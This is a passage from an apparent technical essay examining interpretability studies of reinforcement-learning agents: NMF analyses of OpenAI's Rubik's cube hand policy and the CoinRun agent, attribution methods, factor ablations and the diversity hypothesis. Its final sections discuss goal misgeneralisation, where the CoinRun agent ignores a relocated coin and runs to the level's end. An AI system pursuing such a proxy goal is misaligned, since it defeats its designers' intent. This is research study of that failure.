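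xⱼ · wₖ ≈ Σₗ Hₗⱼ (wₗ · wₖ).

If the factors are never active at the same time, every term with l ≠ k vanishes, and a neuron's colour depends only on its own weights. But if a yellow factor and a blue factor overlap in time, a neuron with weight only in the yellow factor still gets some blue. A neuron's colour therefore reflects both its factor weights and when it was active.

The blog post's timeline shows the colour of the "dominant" group at each time step, but the post does not define the term. It most naturally means the factor with the highest score, but scores from different factors are not on a common scale. Suppose that at some moment a flip factor scores 1 and a rotation factor scores 2, so rotation dominates. Multiplying all the flip scores by 4 and dividing all the flip weights by 4 leaves WH unchanged, but the flip factor now dominates by 4 to 2. Rescaling each factor so that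 its weights have length 1 would make the comparison well defined, although another convention could give a different dominant factor. Such a timeline also assigns a dominant group to every moment, even when two factors are nearly tied or all six scores are close to zero.

### Groups of neurons that matched manoeuvres

Different neurons were active before a successful flip than before a successful rotation. After colouring, Akkaya and colleagues saw four distinct groups: yellow, orange, blue and pink. They compared when each group was active with what the hand was doing, and concluded that each group corresponded to a sequence of coordinated joint movements, which they call a skill. The yellow group was active when the hand flipped the cube back towards the palm. When the policy struggled with a rotation, near the start and end of the rollout, the same group of neurons stayed active for a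 long time.

The blog post makes the broader claim that each of the six groups is associated with a meaningful behaviour. Both accounts could be true if two of the factors dominate at certain moments without giving any set of neurons a distinct colour, or if the blog post shows a different rollout. OpenAI does not explain the difference, or why it chose six factors, which is also the default number in the notebook that accompanies *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. With five or seven factors, some of the groups might have merged or split, and even with six, other factors may fit the data equally well.

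The result is still interesting because no one explicitly trained the policy to organise its behaviour into skills. Akkaya and colleagues found it "quite surprising" that such high-level skills were so easy to identify. But activity that differs before a flip and before a rotation may just reflect the subgoal, which the policy receives at every time step. The subgoal sets a target orientation for the cube in a flip and target angles for its faces in a rotation. A group specific to one way of flipping the cube would be more informative, since the subgoal specifies where the cube should end up but not which fingers should move it there. The yellow group may be an example, but flipping the cube towards the palm might be almost the only way to reach some target orientations.

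The same explanation weakens the blog post's claim that the dominant group alone shows whether the policy is about to spin the cube or rotate the top clockwise. Someone who saw only the current subgoal could often make the same prediction. To show that the groups add information, one would have to test whether the subgoal and the groups together predict the next manoeuvre more accurately on new rollouts than the subgoal alone. OpenAI does not report how accurate its predictions are or how far ahead they work.

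OpenAI researchers did run a predictive test that year on another agent, OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small networks to predict future events, such as the destruction of a building, from the LSTM's hidden state. They tested the predictions on 1,000 games, using recall (the share of events correctly predicted) and a score that also penalises false alarms, and found evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. They also compared versions of the agent from the start of training onwards, which helps separate what training added from what was there before training.

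Comparing the trained network with an untrained one matters because even an untrained network can produce orderly activations if its inputs are orderly. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021), PCA plots of a robot policy with random weights showed about as much structure as plots of the trained policy when both received compressed codes of the camera images. When given full images, the untrained policy did not show this structure. The Rubik's cube policy receives a compact list of positions, angles and goals, so running NMF on an untrained copy would be a useful check, but Akkaya and colleagues do not report one.

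### What probes read from the same memory

The main text of the paper asks whether the recurrent state contains information about the simulated world, such as the size of the cube, and answers with probes. For each rollout, Akkaya and colleagues added the hidden state and the cell state to get a single vector,

z = h + c,

and trained a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units to predict from z whether a quantity was above or below its average. They used states from time steps 1, 30, 60 and 120, the last of which is just under ten seconds into a rollout. They then tested the probes in new worlds with newly drawn values.

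At the first step, the probes did little better than guessing. As the hand manipulated the cube, accuracy for cube size rose above 80%, while accuracy for cube mass stayed at 50–60%, where guessing gives 50%. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that mass matters less to the policy because a heavier cube is only a little harder to rotate, while a larger one is much harder. They note that a policy trained to reorient a solid block stored more about mass, and that it tossed the block around, whereas the Rubik's cube policy flipped the cube more carefully. This explanation is plausible, but the probe results could also mean that mass is harder to infer from slow, careful movements.

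Another probe predicted the cube's size by assigning a probability to each of eight equal size ranges. With no information, its uncertainty would be log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits within five seconds and eventually settled near 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely ranges. The paper does not state whether this result comes from the Rubik's cube policy or the block policy.

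Akkaya and colleagues take the levelling off as a sign that their policies store only as much information as they need to act optimally. This measurement gives limited support for that conclusion. They trained the probe on states from 4.8 seconds into the rollouts, so it could miss extra information if the policy encoded size differently later. The measure also reflects the probe's confidence in its predictions, which can be high even when they are wrong.

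OpenAI also tested whether more varied training makes a policy's memory more informative. Across four block policies, each trained on a wider range of worlds than the last, the accuracy of predicting block size from memory rose from 68% to 75%, 79% and 83%. This fits the hypothesis, but the policies with more varied training had also trained for longer, and the first three were snapshots of a single run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

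Results from a separate policy support the finding about size. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), which describes the predecessor of the Rubik's cube system, the policy's hidden state after five seconds predicted whether a block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

NMF could not have found the cube's size in the recording that OpenAI used. The cube stays the same size throughout a rollout, so if a large cube raised certain activations, it would raise them at all 1,500 time steps, and NMF could not separate that constant contribution from any other. The probes could detect size because they compared many worlds with different cubes. They also needed labels, which the simulator supplied for cube size. Nobody had labelled the moments when the hand flipped the cube towards the palm, and the NMF results suggested that label.

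A failed probe would have been easy to detect, and the probes for cube mass nearly failed. But NMF with six factors always returns six factors, and a person who looks for a behaviour to match each one will often find it. The skill labels would be better supported if someone assigned them from one rollout and then used them to predict the hand's movements in another.

### Does the policy use what its memory contains?

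Akkaya and colleagues erased the policy's entire recurrent state at once. In 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 flips each, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later flips took about 4. When they reset the memory after the 10th and 30th flips, the next flip took longer, and the policy then sped up again. The slowdown was much smaller than the one at the start of a trial. They attribute the smaller slowdown to the position of the cube, which was random at the start but already convenient for the hand by the time of a reset. The policy almost never dropped the cube after a reset.

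OpenAI also changed the simulated world mid-trial without altering the policy's memory. This slowed the policy in a similar way to a memory reset but caused more failures, probably because the policy kept acting as if it were still in the old world. Together, the experiments are good evidence that the policy uses its recurrent state to adapt to the world it is in. They do not show which of the 1,024 units matter, or whether the groups found by NMF have any role.

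Testing a group would require a more selective intervention, such as subtracting the yellow factor's direction from the cell state in simulation whenever the subgoal calls for a flip. If the hand could no longer flip the cube towards the palm but still rotated faces normally, the factor would probably be part of how the policy flips the cube. The result would mean little if subtracting a random direction of the same size did equal damage. Akkaya and colleagues report no such experiment.

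Such a test is more important because the analysis used cell states. The rest of the network uses the hidden state, so if a unit's output gate is close to zero, its cell state can be large without affecting the next action. A group of cells that is active during a flip could be helping to produce the flip or storing something for later.

### Negative values, and the lack of a repetition

The appendix doesn't say how OpenAI handled negative cell states, which anyone repeating the analysis would need to know. Flipping the sign of mostly negative cells, as Carter and colleagues did, is harmless because the sign of a cell state is arbitrary. Reversing the sign of a unit's candidate content g also reverses the sign of its cell state c and, because tanh(−c) = −tanh(c), of its hidden state h. Reversing the weights applied to h then restores the network's original behaviour exactly.

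This does not help with a cell that is positive during flips and negative during rotations. If OpenAI replaced negative values with zero, the data would lose the cell's activity during rotations, and it would look like a pure flip neuron. Splitting the cell into a positive and a negative column, or using semi-NMF, would keep both halves. Each choice could produce different groups.

The evidence also comes from a single two-minute recording, which is enough for roughly thirty manoeuvres at about four seconds per flip. Each skill label may therefore depend on only a few examples. The 1,500 time steps are not independent, since activations at one moment closely resemble those 0.08 seconds later. The appendix does not show whether the same groups appear in other rollouts, or in a policy retrained from a different random starting point.

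No later study appears to have repeated the analysis, and doing so would be difficult. OpenAI released simulated environments for the hand in *Robogym* (2020), but the documentation mentions no trained policy. OpenAI had trained its own policy over several months, on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, with about 13,000 years of simulated experience. A follow-up from the original team became unlikely when the company left robotics, as Oitzman reported in *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (2021).

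Two later studies found similar patterns in other manipulation systems. *Focused Blind Switching Manipulation Based on Constrained and Regional Touch States* (2025) applied PCA to the LSTM in a model that controlled a multi-fingered hand, and found separate clusters for sliding an object and opening its cap. Constraints in the training objective helped to produce this separation, so it did not emerge from learning the task alone. In *Hierarchical and Modular Network on Non-prehensile Manipulation in General Environments* (2025), clusters in a robot policy's internal variables matched skills such as reaching, lifting and reorienting. When the robot had to move an object to a lower platform instead of a higher one, a cluster for dropping replaced the one for lifting.

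## Can NMF show which objects an agent detects and values?

In 2020, a team at OpenAI used NMF to study an agent that plays CoinRun, a simple video game. Two members of the team had worked on *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, and the study applies that article's approach to game screens instead of photographs. The team also removed individual factors from the network and measured how the agent's play changed, a test missing from the analysis of the Rubik's cube policy.

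### The game and the network

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game designed to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never played. The agent's character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right. The space between them contains stationary buzzsaws, enemies that move left and right, boxes to land on, and chasms with lava at the bottom. The level ends when the character touches a hazard or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin.

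A program generates each level from a number called a seed. There are 2³² seeds, so an agent can train on levels that almost never repeat. This is useful because agents readily memorise their training levels. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable with 16,000.

The OpenAI agent trained for about two billion time steps. At each step it receives a 64 by 64 colour image and chooses one of nine actions, three of which do nothing. It has no memory, but two small squares in the top left corner of the image show the character's horizontal and vertical speed as shades of grey, so the agent can infer the character's motion from one image. Since the coin is the only reward, the value function is roughly the probability of finishing the level, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step.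 A coin that the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps has a value of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90% of the full reward.

The network has five convolutional layers, named 1a, 2a, 2b, 3a and 4a, followed by layers that combine information from the whole image and output the value and the action probabilities. To make the network easier to interpret, the team simplified a standard design with 12 convolutional layers and removed the connections that let information skip layers. Using fewer layers seemed to help most, because it concentrated the object detectors in layer 2b instead of spreading them over several layers. The same analysis would probably have been harder on a standard network.

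### Naming the factors of layer 2b

Layer 2b has 32 channels on a 32 by 32 grid. It ends in a ReLU, so its activations are never negative, as NMF requires. The team sampled a few thousand observations, spaced out over the agent's play, arranged the activations in a matrix with one row per position, and applied NMF.

To see what each factor responds to, the team found the observations and positions where it scored highest and displayed the patch of screen at each one. A person then named the factor from its patches. The labels for the 16 factors included "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "left edge of box". Several factors matched the ends of platforms. Others had compound labels, such as "velocity info or left edge of screen", and one label ended in a question mark.

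Patches of this kind show a factor at its most extreme, which can be misleading. A factor labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" is often active on platforms without buzzsaws, but its patches all contain them, so someone who saw only the patches would have called it a buzzsaw detector.

A factor can also respond to unrelated things in different parts of the screen. The coin factor, for example, responds strongly to the horizontal speed square when it is white, meaning the character is moving right at full speed. The team noticed this by finding, for each position, the observation with the strongest activation there. The two responses don't interfere, because the speed square is always in the top left and coins never appear in the left half of the screen. Later layers can therefore distinguish them by position, even though NMF puts them in one factor.

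*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* illustrated its factors with synthetic images, but the same approach produced only shapeless clouds of colour for the CoinRun network. The team studying CoinRun suspects that the network identifies objects from small configurations of pixels, which works on game screens but gives unpredictable results on arbitrary images. The team tried several remedies, including retraining the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork, but none made a noticeable difference. The labels are therefore based on examples from the agent's own play.

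### How much does each activation contribute to the value?

A factor that responds to coins shows that the network detects them, but the value function might not depend on them. To check, the team computed attributions, which measure how much each activation in layer 2b contributed to the value.

Let a be the activations of layer 2b for an observation x, and let F be the rest of the network up to the value output, so that V(x) = F(a). The simplest attribution multiplies each activation by the slope of F with respect to it:

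∇F(a) ⊙ a

Attribution based on the local slope can fail badly when an effect levels off. Suppose the value rises with a single activation a until a reaches 1, then stays constant, so F(a) = min(a, 1). At a = 2 the slope is zero, so the attribution is also zero, even though removing the activation would lower the value by 1.

Integrated gradients, the method that the team used, instead takes the average slope as all the activations grow together from zero to their actual size:

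attribution(x) = ( ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα ) ⊙ a

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by 2 gives the correct attribution of 1. In practice, the team averaged the slopes at ten points, α = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.

The exact attributions add up to a meaningful total. By the chain rule, the derivative of F(αa) with respect to α is ∇F(αa) · a, and integrating this from 0 to 1 gives

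sum of all attributions = F(a) − F(0).

F(0) is the value that the network outputs when every activation in the layer is zero. It was of the same order as the average value, so it is a reasonable baseline. A positive attribution therefore indicates a better chance that the agent will reach the coin, and a negative one indicates a worse chance.

Attributions that sum to the correct total can still split it among activations in debatable ways. If the value rises only when two activations are both present, as in F(a) = a₁a₂, integrated gradients assigns half the increase to each, although removing either would remove the whole increase.

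Some of the CoinRun attributions also had an unexpected sign. Coins usually had positive attributions and enemies negative ones, but in one observation the buzzsaw factor had a positive attribution at one position and a negative attribution next to it. The team's best guess is that this comes from features that tend to occur together. Coins and long walls, for example, both appear at the end of every level. If the end of the level should raise the value by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same value on every ordinary level, but in the second case the wall gets a negative attribution.

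This ambiguity makes it risky to infer an agent's preferences from attributions. In ordinary CoinRun levels the coin is at the end, so an agent trying to reach the coin behaves like one trying to reach the end of the level. When researchers later moved the coin, the agent usually still went to the end. *200 COP in MI Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, a list of open research problems, suggests building on the CoinRun analysis to predict that behaviour in advance.

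### Applying NMF to attributions

The attributions for layer 2b have the same shape as its activations, so the team could arrange them in the same kind of matrix. To avoid negative numbers, it put the positive and negative parts in separate rows, so that an attribution of (0.3, −0.2) for two channels became

(0.3, 0) and (0, 0.2).

Using separate rows for good news and bad news gives each channel a single weight, whereas splitting each channel into two columns gives it two. The same factor can score in the good-news rows for one observation and in the bad-news rows for another, so it is easy to display as one object with two heat maps, one for each sign.

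The drawback is that two channels with opposite attributions at the same position never appear in the same row. NMF is therefore unlikely to group them, even if the network uses them together, as with the coin and the wall in the example above.

With four factors, NMF on the attributions gave "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". The first four of the 16 activation factors were two kinds of wall, the left end of a platform, and the speed display or left edge of the screen. Walls and platforms take up much of a typical screen, so they account for a lot of the activation, but most of them have little bearing on whether the agent will reach the coin. The choice of matrix can therefore affect whether an analyst who looks at only four factors finds the coin, although the comparison is rough because NMF with only four activation factors might have produced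 a different set.

Both kinds of NMF produced factors that were close to single channels, with one large weight and 31 small ones. The team doesn't explain why, but it is probably partly because the attributions were very concentrated. In one observation, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. If a row has a single nonzero entry, an exact fit can use only a factor made of that one channel, because NMF cannot subtract what a factor adds in other channels. Rows with one dominant entry also push the factors towards single channels.

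Here, NMF mostly selected the few channels out of 32 that mattered most for the value. Ranking the channels by total attribution might have selected the same ones, but the team doesn't report that comparison. In a network whose concepts are spread over many channels, NMF would have to combine channels as well as select them, and the CoinRun results provide little evidence about how well it combines them.

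### A coin and a buzzsaw that weren't there

The team built an interface that plays back a whole rollout with the factors drawn over the screen in different colours, next to a graph of the value. The trained agent failed fewer than one level in a hundred, and the interface helped explain some of these failures. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it while the character was in the air. The agent steered to the right, and the buzzsaw came back into view too late to avoid. A network with memory could have kept track of the hidden buzzsaw. In another failure, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made the character step off a box and onto an enemy. The team picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often the interface explains a failure.

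To search for errors more systematically, the team compared the value at each time step with what happened next:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This difference is near zero if the game goes as the value function predicted. Generalised advantage estimation, a standard part of the agent's training algorithm, sums these differences over the coming steps, with a weight that shrinks by a factor of γλ = 0.999 × 0.95 at each step. An unusually high or low total means that either something unexpected happened or the value function's prediction was wrong.

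Two of the cases the team found were what it called hallucinations. In the first, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the coin factor responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall. In the second, the value dropped from 94% to 85% for one step when the buzzsaw factor responded to the character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. A real buzzsaw on the screen contributed less to the drop. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

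This account simplifies the buzzsaw case. Most of the factors in that frame had substantial positive and negative attributions at the same time, which the team could not properly explain. In extreme frames like this one, a large part of the attribution often lies outside the factors, because NMF gives every frame equal weight and a few unusual frames among thousands barely affect the factors. The interface displays the remainder as an extra "residual" factor, so users can see that the named factors leave something out.

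This limitation is awkward because unusual moments are often the ones people most want explained. Hallucination is a plausible explanation in both cases. A more convincing test would be to recolour the character or delete the background shape and check whether the value returned to normal, but the team doesn't report doing this.

### Making the agent blind to buzzsaws

The strongest evidence comes from editing the network. The team removed a factor's direction from the input to the next convolutional layer and counted how often the edited agent failed.

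Subtracting the part of an activation vector that lies along the factor's direction v is the same as multiplying the vector by the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. In this form, the edit can be built into the network's weights. The next layer, 3a, looks at a 5 by 5 window of positions and has a 32 by 32 matrix of weights, K, for each position in the window. Replacing every K with PK has the same effect as removing v from the activations before they reach the layer. Since each factor was nearly a single channel, the edit amounted to setting the weights that read from that channel to zero.

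The team made one agent blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left, then tested each on 10,000 levels. As a comparison, it also had the original agent play a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. The table shows the percentage of levels that each agent failed, according to what the character hit:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
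|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw factor removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy factor removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw factor made deaths by buzzsaw about 34 times as common and left other deaths almost unchanged. Removing the enemy factor had no effect on deaths by buzzsaw. General damage to the network would have increased deaths from both hazards, so this is good evidence that the agent uses these factors to avoid the hazards they are named after.

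The enemy edit was less precise. Deaths from enemies moving right rose from 12 to 97 per 10,000 levels. The team points out that enemies can change direction, so the agent may have failed to notice an enemy moving left that then turned round before the collision. That would explain the increase, though the factor might also help detect enemies moving right.

The team found these factors through their effect on the value, and the edits show that the factors also affect the agent's actions. That makes sense for a network in which the value and the policy share inner layers, but this sharing also limits what we can learn from the test about the agent's values. An agent that fails to dodge a buzzsaw may no longer detect it, and the edit would have this effect whether the agent was trying to reach a coin or just the right-hand wall.

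Removing the buzzsaw factor raised the agent's failure rate by 12.4 percentage points, while making buzzsaws invisible raised it by 31.8. The edit therefore had about 39% of the effect of invisibility, which suggests that the network also detects buzzsaws by other means. Repeating the procedure to remove more directions raised this figure to around 50%, but going further began to harm the agent's other abilities.

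The team concludes that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Some of these may be channels, such as the factor labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", that respond to other things as well as buzzsaws. This would explain why the team couldn't remove the rest of the agent's ability without side effects. The "buzzsaw" factor was labelled correctly and affected behaviour, but it accounted for less than half of the agent's buzzsaw detection.

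Other agents have similar redundancy. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a maze-solving agent and found eleven channels that track the location of its goal. They could partly control where the agent went by changing these channels, and they describe the network's representation of its goal as redundant and distributed.

### The diversity hypothesis

All these results come from layer 2b. The team applied the same analysis to the other convolutional layers, but the features there were much harder to interpret. Those in the earlier layers seemed to be mostly memorised combinations of colours, and those in the later layers were mixtures of objects.

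CoinRun's level generator randomises the arrangement of objects, and the network locates objects in layer 2b. The artwork, by contrast, uses only a handful of visual patterns, and the rules of the game never change. This led the team to propose the diversity hypothesis: a network will usually develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, its training environment is varied enough at that level.

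The argument for the "only if" half is that an agent that sees the same few levels repeatedly can memorise what to do at each point, so it has no incentive to develop a general buzzsaw detector. The "if" half is weaker, because variety that is irrelevant to the task won't produce features. The team expects this half to hold often but not always.

To test the hypothesis, the team trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then independently judged the eight factors that the interface showed for each agent. They considered whether a factor consistently picked out the same objects and whether its attributions made sense. The table gives the average over the two agents for levels completed, and over the four combinations of agent and researcher for interpretability:

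| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its own training levels, so the agents differed in how well they generalised. The agent trained on 100 levels had a value function that rose smoothly towards the end of each level, as if it had memorised how many steps were left, and its NMF factors picked out irrelevant background objects.

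The overall trend is clear, but the two measures don't always rise together. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, the agents got better at new levels but no more interpretable. Between 10,000 and 30,000, performance on new levels was already near its maximum, while the share of interpretable features rose from 68% to 85%. Interpretable features may need more varied training levels than good performance does, but with two agents per row, this could also be noise.

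The ratings were subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The ratings also weren't fully blind, because the researchers could partly guess the number of training levels from the smoothness of the value graph, though they weren't told it. The team stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which introduces some selection bias. The team describes the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

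Some of the relationship between interpretability and generalisation may come from how the researchers defined "interpretable". They marked a factor down if the value depended on background objects, because those should be irrelevant. But an agent that has memorised its levels is likely to depend on the background, and a factor that responds to one particular background object may be easy to understand. A cleaner experiment would ask people to predict where a factor will be active on a new screen, without judging whether it should be active there.

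The team also retrained the agent with randomly generated artwork, which increased the visual variety but didn't make the synthetic images clearer. This complicates the hypothesis too. It can still hold if the variety has to matter for the task, since the agent can otherwise get by with simple visual shortcuts. But that makes the hypothesis harder to test, because someone has to decide in advance which kinds of variety matter.

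### Does later work support the hypothesis?

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with another game, so the later evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from networks that process photographs, for which researchers can compare training sets of very different sizes.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a unit and asked them which of two new images would activate it more. They collected over 130,000 responses for 767 units in nine networks. Networks trained on 400 million images were no easier to interpret than counterparts trained on one million, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. This is evidence against a simple version of the "if" half, in which more variety always helps. It is only weak evidence about the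 "only if" half, since a million photographs may already be varied enough. In CoinRun, too, the improvement flattened out after 30,000 levels.

A later study by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, casts doubt on the measurement. They repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating images with ones that carried little or no information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another, where guessing gives 50%, apparently because they could rule out one of the answers from the weakly activating images alone. This advantage differs between networks, so the raw scores aren't strictly comparable.

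Colin and colleagues asked people to click on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to be active. They compared networks trained on labelled photographs with foundation models, which learn from broader collections of data and serve many purposes. On a scale where 50 is chance, the labelled-data network of matching size scored 86, and the four foundation models scored between 71 and 80. By this measure, the foundation models' features were less interpretable despite the broader data, but the networks also differ in what they were trained to do, so the result can't be attributed to the data.

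The best predictor in that study was how local the features were, meaning how concentrated their activity was in a small part of the image. This fits CoinRun, where a few positions accounted for most of the attribution. The correlation is suggestive at best because it comes from only six networks, but the CoinRun factors may have been easy to interpret partly because buzzsaws and coins are small.

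The closest later work on an agent is *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town. It reuses the design with five convolutional layers for Heist, a maze game in which the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before reaching a gem. The agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels, so the diversity hypothesis would predict recognisable detectors for keys and gems.

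In the first layer, five channels each detect the blue key with over 90% accuracy, five detect the red key and three detect the gem. In later layers, the same channels respond to all four objects, but with different strengths. Adding the same number to every activation in layer 4a was enough to switch the agent's usual first target from the blue key (chosen 93% of the time) to the green key (chosen 94% of the time after the change).

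NMF would have trouble separating objects encoded this way, because a strong response to one key and a weaker response to another lie along the same direction. A single factor would cover both, and its highest-scoring patches would show only the object with the strongest response. Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, did not separate the objects either.

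It is debatable whether this counts against the diversity hypothesis. The keys always come in the same order, even though the mazes vary without limit, so the later layers may need to represent only where the next target is. The code is also fairly easy to understand now that someone has worked it out. The OpenAI team itself asked for a more precise definition of "interpretable feature", and without one, both sides could cite the Heist agent as support.

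## Did the analysis of the CoinRun agent reveal its goal?

*Understanding RL Vision*, the OpenAI study of the CoinRun agent, found a factor that responds to coins and showed that coins usually raise the agent's value function. These findings did not establish that the agent was trying to get the coin. A year later, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) moved the coin, and their agents ran past it to the end of the level.

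### Moving the coin

Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels, in which the coin is always at the far right. They then tested the agents on new levels with the coin at a random but reachable position. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and collected it only by accident.

The team also tested the published OpenAI agent, and it behaved the same way. The network with the coin factor did not pursue coins, and the analysis of ordinary levels had not revealed this.

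The usual name for this kind of failure is goal misgeneralisation. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it remains capable out of distribution but acts as though it were pursuing something other than its reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, state the definition formally. Let R be the true reward, which is 1 for getting the coin, and let R′ be an alternative, which is 1 for reaching the right-hand end. Write π for the agent's policy, and πᴿ and πᴿ′ for policies that maximise R and R′. On the training levels,

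π ≈ πᴿ′ ≈ πᴿ,

and on the altered levels,

π ≈ πᴿ′ ≉ πᴿ.

Koch and colleagues define goals only in terms of behaviour. They say that an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They don't assume that the network represents the goal explicitly, so there may be no "goal feature" for an interpretability method to find.

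An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so measuring how thoroughly it ignores the coin takes some care. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent on ordinary levels and tested it on 50,000 altered ones, where it got the coin 59.13% of the time. A simple program that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it 55.50% of the time. The trained agent also avoids hazards and gets stuck less often, which could easily account for the difference. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. These rates aren't comparable with those of Koch and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

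Varying the coin's position in even a few training levels makes a large difference. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed at random in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels. At 2%, the agents reached the end without the coin only about a third as often as agents trained without random placement. However, agents trained with more varied coin positions also died or got stuck more often, which offset some of the improvement. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original result and reports that agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level even when training coins appeared only in the last 20% of it.

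An agent can also learn to pursue something other than a place. Koch and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went to the star. A factor from the training mazes labelled "yellow gem" would not have helped predict this, because every example of it would have been both yellow and a gem.

### What NMF showed on the altered levels

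The mismatch between the coin factor and the agent's behaviour had two possible explanations. The value function might still respond positively to the coin while the policy did not respond to it, or neither might respond to a coin in an unfamiliar place. To find out, the team ran the OpenAI tools on the altered levels.

The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. On ordinary levels, one factor clearly picked out coins, but on the altered levels several factors had coins in their example patches, some together with buzzsaws and others with coloured ground. None seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings. The team called these results "somewhat inconclusive" because the network was evidently sensitive to the coin, but it wasn't clear how.

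A graph of the value over a single rollout was easier to read. The value may have risen slightly in response to the coin, but it rose far more when the character was about to reach the right-hand wall. This is only one rollout, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Koch and colleagues also computed the slope of the value with respect to each pixel. The end wall received large attributions on both ordinary and altered levels, while the coin, enemies and buzzsaws received them only occasionally. The signs were hard to interpret, since buzzsaws sometimes received positive attributions, so the team looked only at the size of the attributions. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat. That caution is sensible because local slopes can be very misleading when an effect levels off.

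### Hilton's replies

Jacob Hilton, the OpenAI study's first author, agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. His reservations were about the factors and attributions on the altered levels, and they apply to almost any attempt to reuse NMF out of distribution.

One problem was that OpenAI trained its agent on the original CoinRun, but the altered levels came from the version in Procgen, a later collection of games with randomly generated levels. That version lacks the grey squares that show the character's speed, so the observations differed from the training data in more than the coin's position, and were further from it than the team had realised. The missing squares could affect the coin factor in particular, because it also responds to one of them in the original game.

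Hilton also pointed out that the team had used the altered levels both to choose the factors and to compute the attributions. If the coin still contributed to the value but contributed less, NMF might no longer select its direction. The coin factor would then disappear from the results even if the network detected coins as well as before.

The labels were also uncertain, because the examples show only the patches that score highest on a factor. If a factor responds mainly to buzzsaws and slightly to coins, patches with both will tend to score highest, so coins may appear in most of the examples despite contributing little.

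Finally, even a real drop in the coin's attribution could have two causes. The early layers might respond less to a coin in unfamiliar surroundings, or the later layers might give the same response less weight. Hilton suspected a mixture of both.

An experiment could separate these causes. It would use a single version of the game, fit the factors on ordinary levels, and keep them fixed. The researcher would then compare screens that are as similar as possible except for the position of the coin. For a factor made of a single channel, the attribution at the coin's position is

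attribution = score × average slope,

where the score measures how strongly the early layers respond to the coin, and the slope measures how much the later layers make of that response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coin at the end of the level has a score of 2 and a slope of 1.5, which adds 3 percentage points to the value. If a coin in the middle has a score of 1.6 and a slope of 0.25, it adds only 0.4 points. The score has fallen by 20% and the slope by 83%, so the later layers would be responsible for most of the change.

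One could check this by copying the coin's activations from the end of an ordinary level to the middle of an altered one. If the value still didn't rise, weak detection of the coin couldn't be the explanation. One should also record the action probabilities on the same screens to see whether the coin affects what the agent does. Hilton suggested parts of this comparison, but neither he nor the team reported results from it.

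### Why a feature that predicts success need not be the goal

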